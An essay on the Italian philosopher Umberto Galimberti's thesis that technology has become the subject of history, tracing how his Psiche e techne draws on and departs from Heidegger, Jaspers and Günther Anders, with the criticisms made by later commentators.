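# Umberto Galimberti's debt to Heidegger, Jaspers and Günther Anders on technology

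## Who Galimberti is and what he says about technology

Umberto Galimberti (born in Monza in 1942) is an Italian philosopher and psychoanalyst who also writes for the newspaper *la Repubblica*. In his main book on technology, *Psiche e techne* (1999), he argues that technology, once a human tool, has become the subject of history, meaning that it now drives and decides historical change. He took much of the material for this argument, though not all, from the German philosophers Martin Heidegger, Karl Jaspers and Günther Anders.

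### Career and books

Galimberti studied philosophy at the Catholic University of Milan. According to Herder's *Umberto Galimberti*, a publisher's biography, he graduated in 1965 under the philosopher Emanuele Severino with a thesis on Jaspers's philosophical logic. A scholarship he won in 1963 let him attend the University of Basel at the same time, and he met Jaspers there. Lanza and Abrahão (2025), in *Umberto Galimberti*, write that Jaspers encouraged him to study the connections between psychopathology and philosophy, and that Galimberti became his disciple.

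He then spent years translating. Lanza and Abrahão list three volumes of Jaspers, *Sulla verità* (1970), *La fede filosofica* (1973) and *Filosofia* (1978), and one text by Heidegger, *Sull'essenza della verità* (1973). He also wrote a long introduction for an Italian edition of the Heidegger text, and the contents list from its publisher, Morcelliana, includes a section on the dominion of science and technology. This interest may have come partly from Severino, who had written his thesis on Heidegger. It was published in 1950, and Gnoli (2020) reports that an annotated copy was found in Heidegger's library.

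Galimberti's first book, *Heidegger, Jaspers e il tramonto dell'Occidente* ("Heidegger, Jaspers and the decline of the West"), came out in 1975, followed by *Invito al pensiero di Heidegger* ("Invitation to Heidegger's thought") in 1986 and *Psiche e techne* in 1999. He was still writing on Heidegger in 2020, when Veltroni (2020) interviewed him shortly after the publication of *Heidegger e il nuovo inizio* ("Heidegger and the new beginning"). Anders's name does not appear in any of these titles. Galimberti became full professor of philosophy of history at Ca' Foscari University in Venice in 1999, according to Festival della Mente's *Umberto Galimberti*, and has been emeritus there since 2015.

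Galimberti's standing outside Italy is uneven. Brazilian researchers discuss him and several of his books have been translated, but Lanza and Abrahão could not find him in the international handbooks on the philosophy of technology, or even in any of the sixteen chapters of a 2021 collection on Italian philosophy of technology.

### Heidegger, Jaspers and Anders

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who wrote *Being and Time* (1927), spent his life asking what it means for anything to be. In his 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology", he argued that the essence of modern technology, which he called *Gestell*, is a way the world appears to people, as something to order and use.

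Karl Jaspers (1883–1969) was a psychiatrist before he became a philosopher, and taught at Heidelberg and later Basel. He wrote about human existence and its limits, about mass life inside what he called the apparatus, and, in a 1958 book, about the atom bomb.

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German Jewish philosopher and writer who fled the Nazis in 1933 and campaigned against nuclear weapons after the war. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The obsolescence of human beings", two volumes, 1956 and 1980), is about people who cannot keep up with what they produce.

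Heidegger and Jaspers were close friends in the 1920s, but Heidegger's support for Nazism drove them apart. Anders had been Heidegger's student. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt was Heidegger's student and lover at Marburg, wrote her doctorate under Jaspers, and was married to Anders for some years. When Galimberti brought up Anders in an interview with the Brazilian magazine IHU On-Line (2014), he introduced him as Arendt's husband.

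### The argument of *Psiche e techne*

The introduction to *Man in the Age of Technics*, which came out in a rough English version in 2012, sets out Galimberti's whole argument. In it he gives the word technology (*tecnica*; some translators write "technique" or "technics") two meanings. It covers all technical devices together, which make up the apparatus, and the rationality that governs their use, in which all that matters is whether a thing functions and how efficiently. In the 2014 interview he emphasized the second meaning. Machines, he said, are merely *tecnologia*, while *tecnica* is a way of reasoning that seeks the most results from the fewest means. On this definition, an office protocol is as much a part of technology as a turbine is.

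Galimberti rejects as a fable the common view that technology is neutral and that people decide whether to use it well or badly. He argues that people live inside a world that technical organisation has shaped in every detail, and that living there changes their habits and even their desires, so they do not stand outside technology and pick it up when they need it.

Galimberti's argument starts from biology and draws on Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), a German philosopher who described the human being as a deficient creature. An animal's instincts tell it what to notice and what to do. Humans have few fixed instincts, so they have to act, using techniques to make a habitable world out of one they do not understand. Technology therefore began as a remedy for a biological lack. Galimberti concludes that humans would have died out without technical action, and that the looseness of their instincts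 let them acquire through culture the stability that animals have by nature. In this sense, he says, technology is the essence of man. He credits Gehlen with the evidence and adds a list of predecessors that runs from Plato and Aquinas through Kant and Herder to Nietzsche and Bergson, but does not include Heidegger, Jaspers or Anders. The short book described in Heos.it's *L'uomo nell'età della tecnica* (2024) again starts from Gehlen's deficient creature.

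This argument also concerns the "psyche" in the book's title. Galimberti argues that if action came first, psychologists are wrong to start from a soul or a consciousness, because these are left over once people have acted and found their way about. He wants a psychology of action instead. Lanza and Abrahão quote an example from later in the book in which the anticipated action gives a glass its meaning: it is a container for someone about to drink and a blunt weapon for someone about to attack.

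This theory of dependence explains why humans have never lived without technology, and it applies even to a flint axe. It does not explain why humans should ever lose control of technology, so Galimberti also distinguishes ancient from modern technology. In antiquity, he says, people used technology within the city walls, and the city was an enclave in a nature that no one could alter. Even Prometheus, who gave humans the arts, admits in Aeschylus's play that the arts are far weaker than necessity. Today the city reaches to the ends of the earth and nature is the enclave. Francis Bacon had already announced around 1600 that knowledge is power, but the technology of his day was still too limited to threaten human control over it.

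Galimberti argues that this growth becomes a change of kind. He uses a principle from Hegel's *Logic* that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality, as when heated water turns to steam. When technical means barely sufficed for human needs, people first had an end and then looked for the means. Once the means have grown enough to serve any end, people look at the means they have and discover in them what they might want. In 2014 Galimberti gave the example of human cloning, saying that nobody ever set out to do it and that researchers saw it was possible. On his account, a scientist asked why he has studied one amino acid for twenty years will answer that he does not know, only that one should find out whatever can be found out.

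Galimberti then turns to money, and takes from Karl Marx the idea that when money mediates all goods and all needs, getting money becomes the end. To get it, people will if necessary sacrifice the production and needs that gave money its purpose. For example, a baker bakes bread because people are hungry, sells it, and buys shoes. Money here is only a means of exchanging the bread for the shoes. But if he needs money to get anything, including flour, housing and a doctor, he must want money first, and he can want it before he knows what he will spend it on. He then has a reason to judge the bread by what it earns, and even to leave the street without bread if he can make more by selling the flour elsewhere.

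The argument about money also applies to technical capacity. A government that wants to cure its citizens and one that wants to conquer its neighbours both need laboratories, energy and communications, so both will pursue these first. Galimberti says technology becomes an end because people can reach none of their goals without it, not because it sets itself a goal.

Being necessary for every end may not be enough to make something an end in itself. People need air for everything they do, and no one would call breathing the goal of civilisation. Money is different because people can always use more of it, and those who have more tend to beat those who have less. Galimberti needs to show that technology is similar, and he draws on his old teacher, Severino, to do so. He credits Severino with the general point that when a means is necessary for every end, getting the means becomes the true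 end. In the body of the book he also quotes a longer passage from 1989, reproduced by Lanza and Abrahão, in which Severino writes that the apparatus already has its own objective, which is to keep increasing its capacity to achieve objectives of any kind. Believers in an ideology think they are using the apparatus for their purposes, but they have to keep it powerful to achieve anything, so their purposes come second.

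Galimberti illustrated his view of technology to IHU On-Line with the end of the Soviet Union. In 1960, he said, Soviet technology was equal to American technology or slightly ahead, and communism could not have fallen. By 1989 it was hopelessly behind, and communism fell. He dismissed hunger, surveillance and closed borders as causes. This is weak as history, since two dates prove very little and the Soviet state had other troubles, but it makes his point very clear. He means that a regime with a grand purpose lasted only while its technical means kept up with its rival's.

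Lanza and Abrahão write that Galimberti "seems" to have derived the reversal of means and ends from Jaspers's 1958 book on the atom bomb, in which they find the idea that technology loses its final purposes as tools grow independent of human activity. The case for Marx and Severino is stronger, because Galimberti names both at this point in his introduction and quotes Severino at length in the book.

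Galimberti says that people in a world of means become functionaries. (The English version has "official", but the Portuguese translation of *Psiche e Techne* has *funcionário*, which is closer.) A functionary's identity shrinks to the function the apparatus assigns him. His superiors can hold him to account for doing his task properly, but the task's purpose is not his concern. Good and evil, in Galimberti's account, have turned into "well done" and "badly done". In the interview he asked whether we should call a man who makes anti-personnel mines a worker or a criminal. He thought we should call him a worker, because he does his job well and would take a better-paid one tomorrow.

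With this step Galimberti departs from Marx. Marx called it alienation when workers lose themselves in what they produce, and blamed capitalism. Galimberti thinks this diagnosis assumes a human subject who has lost something and could get it back, and an opponent who has taken it. In his view, neither exists any more. Owners and workers obey the same requirements of efficiency, so there is no master left to overthrow, and people who cannot picture any alternative do not feel alienated. They identify with the apparatus, a formulation he credits to R. Madera. This is perhaps the least secure part of the argument. Plenty of people hate their jobs and say so. Galimberti himself describes a "functional schizophrenia" in which the role someone performs conflicts with the person he would like to be, and if that conflict still hurts, the identification cannot be complete.

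From this Galimberti draws his main conclusion, that technology has replaced humanity as the subject of history, with nature at its disposal as a stock of material (an idea from Heidegger) and human beings as its functionaries. The conclusion comes from Anders, who had already called technology the subject of history, though most of the steps leading to it come from other sources. Galimberti is inconsistent about what "subject" means. In the introduction he denies that technology proposes anything to itself, and in a 2014 interview he said that it is a rationality and not an entity. A few answers later in the same interview, he said that technology wants itself and its own development. The argument from Marx and Severino supports only the weaker claim that everyone's separate pursuit of means adds up to a direction nobody chose.

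Even the sober version is drastic, as he shows with politics and ethics. Plato thought of politics as the royal art, which set the purposes of all the other arts. Galimberti says that politicians now look to the economy before they decide, and businesses look to the available technology, so the decision has been made before it reaches a parliament. In ethics, Christians and Kantians judge the intention behind an action, but Oppenheimer's intentions matter little to the bomb's victims. Max Weber asked people to answer for the *foreseeable* consequences of their actions, but that fails too if people can now do far more than they can foresee.

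This last thought is close to Anders's Promethean gap, the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine or feel. Galimberti ends his introduction by saying that the greatest danger lies in this inadequacy of the psyche, and that a "feeble hope" lies in enlarging our capacity to comprehend. Lanza and Abrahão emphasize that hope, arguing that Galimberti is no technopessimist because he trusts human adaptation, anticipation and imagination to recover some of what has been lost. But Galimberti himself says that greater comprehension would not be enough to dominate technology and would only keep it from happening to people without their knowledge. When IHU On-Line asked him whether Western societies were in a dead end, he answered that they were and that it was useless to hope.

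## What Galimberti takes from Heidegger and Jaspers, and where he leaves them

Galimberti opens his introduction to *Psiche e techne* with a quotation from *Gelassenheit* (1959), in which Heidegger says that the technical transformation of the world disturbs him less than people's unreadiness for it. Castro (2024), in *A idade da técnica*, a critical study in the Brazilian journal *Intuitio*, also connects Galimberti's subtitle, "man in the age of technology", to Heidegger, who had used nearly the same phrase in an essay on poets. Galimberti adopts much of Heidegger's description of the technical world but rejects its underlying idea that technology is a way in which truth comes to light.

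### Heidegger's lecture

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger starts from two things everyone says about technology, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He grants that both are correct, even for jet aircraft and power plants, but they don't explain what a means is.

A means brings something about, so Heidegger turns to causes. In the traditional doctrine, a silver chalice has four causes: the silver, the shape, the rite it will serve, and the silversmith. Modern people tend to think only of the silversmith as a cause, since he produces the effect. Heidegger claims that for the Greeks all four shared responsibility for letting the chalice appear. He calls this bringing-forth, and it also happens when a blossom opens. Whatever comes forth passes from hiddenness into the open, which is how he understands *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth. For Heidegger,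 then, technology is a way of revealing, in which things show up for people as what they are.

Heidegger thinks modern technology also reveals, but by "challenging" nature to supply energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. A peasant sows grain and leaves the growing to the soil. In a mining district, by contrast, the land appears as a coal deposit, and people stockpile the coal so that its heat is available whenever a factory needs it.

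Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The river's pressure turns the turbines, the turbines drive the machines that generate current, and a network distributes it. The old wooden bridge had joined the banks for centuries and left the river as it was, whereas the plant makes the river a part of itself, as its supplier of water pressure. Heidegger asks his audience to compare this Rhine with the one in Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine". He grants that the river may still be there in the landscape, but only as a sight that the vacation industry has on call for its tour groups.

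Heidegger calls things "standing reserve" (*Bestand*) when they count only as supplies on call. An airliner on a runway is standing reserve because it matters only as something ready for take-off. He uses *Gestell*, an ordinary German word for a frame or rack, to name whatever summons people to order the world in this way. It is not a machine, or all machines together. People do the ordering, but none of them decided that the world should appear as reserve, just as Plato did not decide that reality should show itself in Ideas. Heidegger counts early modern physics as a herald of Gestell because physicists already treated nature as a system of forces that they could calculate in advance, more than a century before power machinery.

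The danger is that people will come to see themselves as reserve too. Heidegger points to talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather did, but he now works for a timber industry that needs cellulose for paper, which goes to newspapers that shape opinion. Heidegger says people are on the brink of becoming *mere* reserve just when they feel like lords of the earth. He doesn't say they have already become it, because they take part in the ordering. He worries more about losing every other way of letting things appear than about lethal machines. He doesn't think this loss is inevitable, and quotes Hölderlin's line that a saving power grows where the danger is. Someone who sees that technology is a way of revealing also sees that revealing needs human beings. Heidegger hopes that art, which the Greeks also called *techne*,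 can help, but he doesn't promise that it will.

### What Galimberti keeps

Galimberti's statement that technology has nature at its disposal comes straight from this lecture, but the debt is hard to see in the English version of his introduction, which says that technology uses nature "as its background". The Italian word is *fondo*, which is also the word for *Bestand* in the Italian translation of Heidegger that Morfino quotes in *Marx pensatore della tecnica*.

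Heidegger's forester is a forerunner of the functionary, as Galimberti acknowledges. In a passage that Castro quotes, he calls Heidegger's remarks on the "employability" of human beings analogous to his own, despite the distance between them. But Galimberti goes further than Heidegger by claiming that a person's identity shrinks *entirely* to a function. This creates a difficulty that Heidegger avoided, because if people are only their functions, it is hard to say who could notice the danger.

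The two also differ over who gives the forester his orders. Heidegger mentions the profit motive in passing, but Morfino makes much more of it and proposes that Gestell is the capitalist mode of production. Like Gestell, capitalism belongs to the human world although nobody designed it. It also has no natural stopping point, since a capitalist who has turned 100 into 110 has the same reason to invest the 110. Galimberti can't accept this proposal, because he thinks the technical age begins when means no longer serve any end, not even profit.

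Morfino makes his proposal while criticising Kostas Axelos, a Greek Marxist whom he accuses of vulgarising and impoverishing Heidegger. Axelos, Morfino says, saw only a difference of degree between the first tools and large-scale industry. Morfino's criticism is not about Galimberti, but Galimberti runs a similar risk when he calls technology the essence of man from the beginning, a view he supports with Gehlen's biology. For Heidegger, modern technology breaks with ancient technology because it reveals by challenging rather than by bringing-forth. Galimberti has to derive the break from growth alone, using Hegel's principle that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality.

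He also keeps the warning from *Gelassenheit* but drops the advice that came with it. The title means "releasement", Heidegger's term for saying yes and no to technical devices at once, by using them while staying free to let go of them at any time. Galimberti rules this out because, on his account, nobody stands far enough outside technology to put it down. He does keep Heidegger's complaint, at the end of the same quotation, that thought has not yet caught up with what is happening. His explanation for this lag comes largely from Anders.

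### Two departures

Galimberti disagrees with Heidegger mainly about truth. If technology reveals, as Heidegger holds, an engineer brings to light something already present in nature. Galimberti argues that truth in the technical age is a practice of domination, in which whatever works counts as true.

Galimberti's reason is historical. The Greeks contemplated an order that nobody had made, whereas the God of the Bible made the world by an act of will and gave human beings dominion over it. On Galimberti's account, the Hebrew word for truth, *emet*, means doing what God has prescribed, so doing came to rank above contemplating. He argues that Bacon, Descartes and Galileo still worked within this theology. Castro supports him by citing the closing words of *Novum Organum*, where Bacon says that humanity lost its innocence and its power over creation in the Fall, and can partly recover its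 innocence through faith and its power through the arts and sciences. Galimberti thinks that Heidegger, because he focused on Greece, missed the reason for this change and so did not see that it was irreversible.

According to Lanza and Abrahão, Galimberti also holds, against Heidegger, that technology can make the impossible possible. The passage they quote is less direct. He says that if science only unveils possibilities that already exist, it remains an expression of nature's own evolution, and even the "impossible" turns out to have been possible all along. This reads as an objection to the whole idea of unveiling. If a follower of Heidegger said that nylon, which does not occur in nature, was a hidden possibility of coal and air, he could say the same about anything manufactured, and "unveiling" would explain very little.

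I think the objection is good, but the two men may be closer than Lanza and Abrahão suggest. They also quote Heidegger's notes on overcoming metaphysics, written between 1936 and 1946, in which he says that technology forces the earth out of the circle of what is possible for it. So he too saw that something was happening that nature would not have done by itself, though he didn't regard it as a triumph over the impossible.

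Galimberti also departs from Heidegger's view, given in an interview that *Der Spiegel* published in 1976, that only a god could still save us. Galimberti calls this an illusion. He says that religion first gave technology a place in a plan of salvation and that technology then caused religion's decline, so it is too late to appeal to God against technology.

This is a strong reply to a Christian who hopes for help, but a weaker one to Heidegger, whose "a god" was not the God of the Bible. Heidegger thought people could at most prepare themselves, through thinking and poetry, for a god's arrival or absence. In the 1953 lecture he had already said that God sinks to a mere cause once people think of everything as cause and effect. He and Galimberti therefore agree that technical thinking damages religion, but Heidegger believed there was still something to wait for.

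Galimberti ends *Psiche e techne* with a little hope. Under a heading to the effect that night has not yet fallen, he says that four-fifths of humanity live with technical products but do not yet have a technical mentality. Castro compares this to Heidegger's use of Hölderlin, since both men describe a situation with no way out and then end on a hope they hardly explain. The comparison seems fair, although Galimberti's hope at least rests on a claim about actual people. That claim gets weaker as the technical mentality spreads.

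### Has technology changed since Heidegger's day?

The bookshop Libreria Coletti describes Galimberti's later book *Heidegger e il nuovo inizio* as a fundamental step beyond Heidegger. According to its description, people in Heidegger's time could still consider technology a tool in human hands, but today technology is the environment people live in, and they are its functionaries.

Heidegger did not share the view, surely common around 1950, that technology is a tool. In *The Turning* (English translation 1977), which is based on a 1949 lecture, he wrote that technology only *seems* to be a means in human hands, and that human beings now have to lend a hand to technology. This is already close to Galimberti's idea of the functionary. But Galimberti thinks that technology was once a tool and has outgrown that role, whereas Heidegger thought that the word "tool" had never captured the essence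 of technology, even in ancient Greece. Galimberti's supposed step forward is therefore partly a return to the view Heidegger was arguing against, though Galimberti applies it only to the past.

### The charge of naturalism

Castro himself objects that Galimberti, in trying to improve on Heidegger, falls back on a naturalistic model, which explains human existence as a fact of biology. Heidegger wrote that the essence of man is existence, meaning that human beings are open to a world and to the question of what it is to be. Galimberti says this can be understood at the biological level, where humans "stand out" from nature because they lack fixed instincts. He then builds his account of the mind on this lack, adding Freud's theory of the drives, the writer Heinrich von Kleist's idea that consciousness begins when something disturbs a smooth movement, and the philosopher Helmuth Plessner's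 idea that humans are never quite at the centre of themselves.

Castro thinks the drawback is clearest where Galimberti treats language as a substitute that relieves people of acting physically. But speaking is also a way of acting, and it makes new kinds of action possible. With language, moving a piece of wood can become a move in chess, and a signed paper can become a promise. Promising had no earlier bodily form for words to replace.

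Galimberti can be defended fairly well from his own texts. In his introduction he himself attacks naturalistic psychology, because it starts from experiments on animals and so misses how different humans are from them. He also argues that human nature is not stable but changes with what people do, and he cites Nietzsche's phrase about the animal that is not yet stabilised. On this view, we can learn from biology only that humans lack something, not what they will make of themselves. On language, Lanza and Abrahão quote him as saying that symbols "do not signify but act", which is close to Castro's point about chess.

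This reply answers the charge that Galimberti reduces people to their biology, but it doesn't fully answer Castro's main worry, which is about the order of explanation. Galimberti begins with a biological lack and derives openness to the world from it. A follower of Heidegger will say that a biologist who compares humans with animals must already live in a world where things make sense, so the openness comes first. Castro also finds a tension in the book as a whole. If every humanist category has failed, he asks, who is doing the interpreting? Still, he thinks Galimberti had good reason to be dissatisfied with Heidegger, who never found a way to engage with the sciences, biology in particular. Anyone who wants philosophy to take account of evolution may accept Galimberti's naturalism despite these objections.

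### Jaspers on psychiatry and the apparatus

Galimberti's new psychology also departs from Jaspers. In *General Psychopathology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Jaspers* dates to 1913, Jaspers distinguished explaining from understanding. A psychiatrist explains a condition from outside by finding its cause, such as a brain infection that leads to dementia. He understands a patient by seeing how one mental state grows out of another, as when a man who has caught others cheating him becomes suspicious. Jaspers thought psychiatry needed both.

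In his introduction, Galimberti rejects both psychologies that "explain" and psychologies that "comprehend", because neither starts from action. Jaspers, his former teacher, had organised psychiatry around these two verbs. Galimberti doesn't name him here, however, and his "comprehending" is much broader than Jaspers's "understanding", since it includes behavioural and cognitive psychology.

Galimberti stays closer to Jaspers on the apparatus. FutureLearn's *What was Karl Jaspers' philosophy of technology?*, part of an online course, traces the idea to *Man in the Modern Age* (1931), in which Jaspers describes workers, machines and bureaucracy as one great machine that supplies the masses with what they need. Jaspers argues that only technical advances had allowed the world's population to grow from about 850 million in 1800 to about 1,800 million when he was writing. Most people could therefore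 no longer live without the apparatus, which treats them as interchangeable performers of functions. He includes the people at the top, who rise by pleasing their superiors and hiding their ambition, and who are slaves of their functions like everyone else. He thinks even the stages of life lose their meaning, because a person who counts only as a function has to be young, or at least look young.

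In this account, people also cannot become attached to mass-produced goods, because they are all the same. In a passage that FutureLearn quotes from Jaspers's *Philosophy*, which Galimberti later translated, Jaspers imagines people who all satisfy their needs with identical, replaceable things. They depend on one another completely without ever having to meet, and their only remaining freedom is "the freedom to watch".

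This is very close to Galimberti's functionary, and in one respect closer than Heidegger's forester is, because Jaspers was writing about offices and careers as well as nature. Yet Jaspers thought that people want to be themselves and rebel when the apparatus leaves them no room for it. He believed this tension could never end, because each side needs the other. Without the apparatus the masses would starve, but an apparatus that had absorbed everyone would also collapse, since at crucial moments it needs leaders who can judge for themselves. Galimberti keeps the apparatus and mostly drops this resistance. In his account people identify with their functions, so the apparatus has no inner limit of the kind Jaspers described. Jaspers seems to me more convincing here, because an organisation made up entirely of people who follow procedure does badly when something happens that the procedure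 does not cover.

### Is technology neutral?

After the war Jaspers changed his mind about technology. In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949) he argued that it is only a means, neither good nor evil in itself. It cannot generate goals, so people have to supply them and are responsible for the result. He had earlier written of a "demonism of technology", but did not regard it as a property of technology itself. He now also saw benefits in technology: it brings engineers close to the laws of nature, its constructions can be beautiful, and modern transport and media let people experience the earth as one whole for which they can feel responsible.

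Jaspers applied this view to the atom bomb in his 1958 book. He did not expect technical experts or ordinary diplomacy to remove the threat. He argued that people needed a new way of thinking, a moral change that would begin in individuals and then reach politics. This demand only makes sense if human beings can still take control of what they have made.

Heidegger thought that people are at technology's mercy in the worst possible way when they regard it as neutral. He agreed with Jaspers that technology is not demonic, and he knew that people can use atomic energy for destruction or for peace. But in both cases they have already treated uranium as a store of energy available on demand, and someone who asks only about good and bad uses will never notice this.

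Galimberti agrees with Heidegger that technology is not neutral, but for a more down-to-earth reason, which is that living in a technical world changes people. Someone can use a car to get to hospital or to a bank robbery, and Jaspers had this kind of choice in mind. But once most people own cars, shops and jobs move out of walking distance, and even people who would rather not drive have to, which no individual driver chose, however well he uses his car.

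Part of this dispute is about the word "neutral". Jaspers called technology neutral because it does not determine what people use it for. Galimberti denies that it is neutral because using it changes people, and the Jaspers of 1931 would have agreed that it does. Both claims can be true. The remaining disagreement is over whether people already changed by technology can still take control of it. Jaspers thought they could and had a duty to try, whereas Galimberti thinks they can at best understand what is happening to them.

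The same disagreement makes it hard to accept Lanza and Abrahão's suggestion that Galimberti got his thesis about means and ends from Jaspers's 1958 book. They report that Galimberti discusses more than ten of Jaspers's texts in *Psiche e techne*, so he may well have taken a hint from the 1958 book. But they cite no supporting passage from Jaspers, and their bibliography lists none of his works. According to FutureLearn, Jaspers concluded in 1949 and 1958 that technology remains a means *because* it can set no goals of its own. Galimberti starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, by the step he credits to Marx and Severino. Jaspers's 1931 concept of the apparatus is a much more likely influence on him.

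## Anders's gap between making and imagining, and Galimberti's version of it

By 1956, Anders had made much the same case as Galimberti against the neutrality of technology. When he told a conference that radio and television feed people phantoms of the world, someone called out that everyone was free to switch off the set, or not to buy one. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) answers that switching off changes little, because anyone who does so still lives among people who know the world from their sets, and organisers already arrange real events to broadcast well. He concludes that devices are not means, because people choose a means after they have chosen an end, but devices form a system that has settled a good deal before anyone chooses. He therefore asks what technology makes of us before we can make anything of it. Lanza and Abrahão quote a passage late in *Psiche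 e techne* in which Galimberti warns of a point where people no longer ask what they can do with technology, but what it can do to them.

### The gap

Anders thought people fail to notice what is happening because of the Promethean gap between what they can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. In the doctoral thesis *Günther Anders*, Cozzi (2011) reports that Anders described all his writings as variations on this idea. Anders traced it to the bombing of Hiroshima, after which he sat for hours in front of a blank page, determined to write about the event but unable to.

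Anders describes a gap between producing (*herstellen*) and imagining (*vorstellen*, literally "to place before"). A carpenter pictures a table before making it. Anders thinks modern production reverses this order, so that things exist before anyone has pictured how large their effects are. He calls people today utopians in reverse because they make things whose effects they cannot imagine, while a utopian has ideas he cannot carry out.

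The gap between production and imagination widens because only production accumulates. Engineers start from what other engineers have already achieved, so technical power can keep growing, but people can't build on yesterday's grief to feel a greater one. Anders accepts that human faculties never matched perfectly, but he thinks the mismatch was small and harmless before industry. Rasini's *Il postmoderno è antiquato* quotes his remark that the mismatch becomes a real problem once the faculties lose sight of one another.

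Anders's main example is the bomb. In a passage quoted in *Las figuras de Prometeo en La obsolescencia del hombre de Günther Anders* (Salinas-Leal, 2025), he says that people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot imagine the consequences, and that they can kill hundreds of thousands by bombing but cannot mourn them. A crew can kill more people with a larger bomb without working any harder, but a man who may grieve for years over his brother cannot do that a hundred thousand times over when he reads about a destroyed city. Feeling may even shrink as the number of dead grows. In his open letter to Klaus Eichmann, the son of Adolf Eichmann, Anders writes that a single murder fills us with horror, ten may still stir something, and six million remains just a number.

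Anders calls events of this size supraliminal, in contrast to subliminal stimuli, which are too faint to notice. Supraliminal events are too large to take in, even for someone who knows the exact death toll. As a moral consequence, the inhibition against an act weakens as its possible effect grows, so a man who could never stab a stranger may be able to release a bomb.

Anders does not attribute this to repression, because people can only repress something they have first experienced as terrible. The philosopher Elena Pulcini, whom Cozzi cites, attributes it to denial, in which people know the facts but keep them from affecting their feelings. The explanation affects the cure, because people in denial can be confronted with what they know, while people who lack the capacity to feel it have to acquire that capacity first.

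### Promethean shame and the subject of history

The nineteenth-century Prometheus was proud of owing everything to himself. Anders's modern Prometheus is ashamed in front of his machines, because someone designed them and he was merely born. Engineers can repair, improve and replace a machine, but a human being wears out and exists in only one copy.

Anders finds this shame in the factory. In *Modern Times*, Chaplin's worker is horrified to discover that he has become a piece of machinery, but Anders considers this reaction out of date. Today's worker wants to be a good machine part, and he notices himself only when he fumbles and falls behind. Some people alter their bodies to suit machines. Anders objects that people who judge themselves by machines give up the freedom to set their own standards. He doesn't claim that they violate human nature, because he thinks humans have no fixed nature.

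Some of Anders's evidence is unconvincing. He took make-up for an attempt to look manufactured, but, as Cozzi points out, make-up is very old. Anders admitted that he exaggerated and, as Salinas-Leal explains, defended exaggeration as a method because, like a microscope, it enlarges things that would otherwise stay invisible. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many people feel this shame.

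In the second volume (1980), Anders claims that technology has become the subject of history. According to Astone's *Se la tecnica diventa il soggetto della storia*, he states this most clearly in essays from 1978, whose epigraph gives our destiny as politics in 1815, the economy in 1845 and technology in 1945. Anders writes that people in the industrial countries have dethroned themselves, or let themselves be dethroned, and put technology in their place. They are now only "co-historical", meaning they are present in a history that technology makes.

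Heidegger had called human beings the shepherds of being, but Anders calls them shepherds of their products, because they look after machines and, above all, use up what machines produce so that production can go on. Rasini explains that Anders counts weapons among these products. A napalm bomb is used up when it is dropped, as a sandwich is when it is eaten, so the arms industry also needs consumers.

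Anders is more convincing about politicians. Governments put off the problem of nuclear waste because they trust that technology will solve it one day, and they chase every new development for fear of falling behind. He supports his larger claim by pointing out that humanity's survival now depends on technology, but this only shows that technology is very important. A village's survival can depend on a river without the river being the subject of the village's history. Besides, people who have dethroned themselves have *done* something, so they still seem to be subjects of a kind.

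### Where Galimberti follows Anders

In "Man in the Age of Technics", the English version of his introduction, Galimberti names Anders once, crediting him with the view that humans are decidedly inferior to their machines and unaware of it. This leaves out the shame Anders describes, which requires some awareness of that inferiority. Galimberti's functionary identifies with the apparatus, whereas Anders's worker tries to and fails, and is ashamed of whatever in him is still human. Anders can therefore explain why people feel a conflict between their role and themselves, which Galimberti also describes but has trouble fitting into his theory.

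Galimberti takes much more from Anders than this one credit suggests. On the first page he wonders whether our way of being human is too "antiquated" for the technical age, using the word from Anders's Italian title, *L'uomo è antiquato*. Near the end he describes Anders's gap without naming him, saying that our unlimited capacity to produce has overtaken our limited capacity to imagine. He adds that as the apparatus grows more complicated, people perceive less and less of the processes and purposes "of which we are part and condition". Cozzi quotes nearly the same phrase from the letter to Klaus Eichmann, in which Anders says that we cannot understand procedures of which we are parts or conditions.

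Galimberti then says that our feeling stops "at the threshold of a certain grandeur" and leaves us cold. This is Anders's idea of the supraliminal, though Galimberti does not use the word. He concludes that we have become "emotional illiterates", putting the phrase in quotation marks without naming its source, which according to Cozzi is Anders.

In the same passage Galimberti says that for the Nazis "exterminate" simply meant "work". Anders had written that the employee of a death camp did not act but worked. He had learned in ordinary jobs that the final product was not his concern, so he could take part in mass murder with a clear conscience because he had "only" collaborated.

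The two men use this example differently. Galimberti dates the birth of the technical age to the Nazi camps and treats their cruelty as beside the point. For Anders, the camps were a stage on the way to Hiroshima, where the bomber crews never saw the people they killed. In a text of 1979 he called Auschwitz morally far more horrible than Hiroshima, and warned against seeing its murderers only as machine parts, since many had enjoyed their cruelty. He also said that the Nazis killed the Jews as an end in itself. That makes the camps an awkward model for an age in which, according to Galimberti, everything is only a means.

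Galimberti's account of mass culture also resembles Anders's. Galimberti says that the mass used to be a crowd in one place but now consists of millions of individuals who each consume the same things "as a soloist", with an illusion of privacy. Anders called such people mass hermits, and the first chapter of his essay on radio and television is titled "The world delivered to the home". People in a crowd can see that they are doing what everyone else does, and both thinkers believe that isolation makes this conformity harder to notice.

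Galimberti and Anders both hold that technology has become the subject of history, but they explain the change differently. Galimberti attributes it to the growth of means, which nobody could have refused, while Anders describes it as an abdication by human beings. Rasini stresses that for Anders people are not innocent victims, because they widen the gap between making and imagining by settling comfortably behind the new subject.

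Some of Galimberti's details here also closely resemble Anders's. Anders describes modern history as an uninterrupted, instant cancellation of the present, and Galimberti says that technical memory consists in the rapid cancellation of present and past. Anders argued that nuclear tests were no longer experiments, because their effects were so large that they were historical events. Galimberti extends this to technology in general. He says that once the laboratory is as large as the world, we can hardly call something an experiment if it changes the world irreversibly.

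The body of *Psiche e techne* has further parallels with Anders. Lanza and Abrahão quote Galimberti as saying that all acts and objects have become "means", and that the means now justify the ends. Cozzi quotes Anders making both claims in almost the same words.

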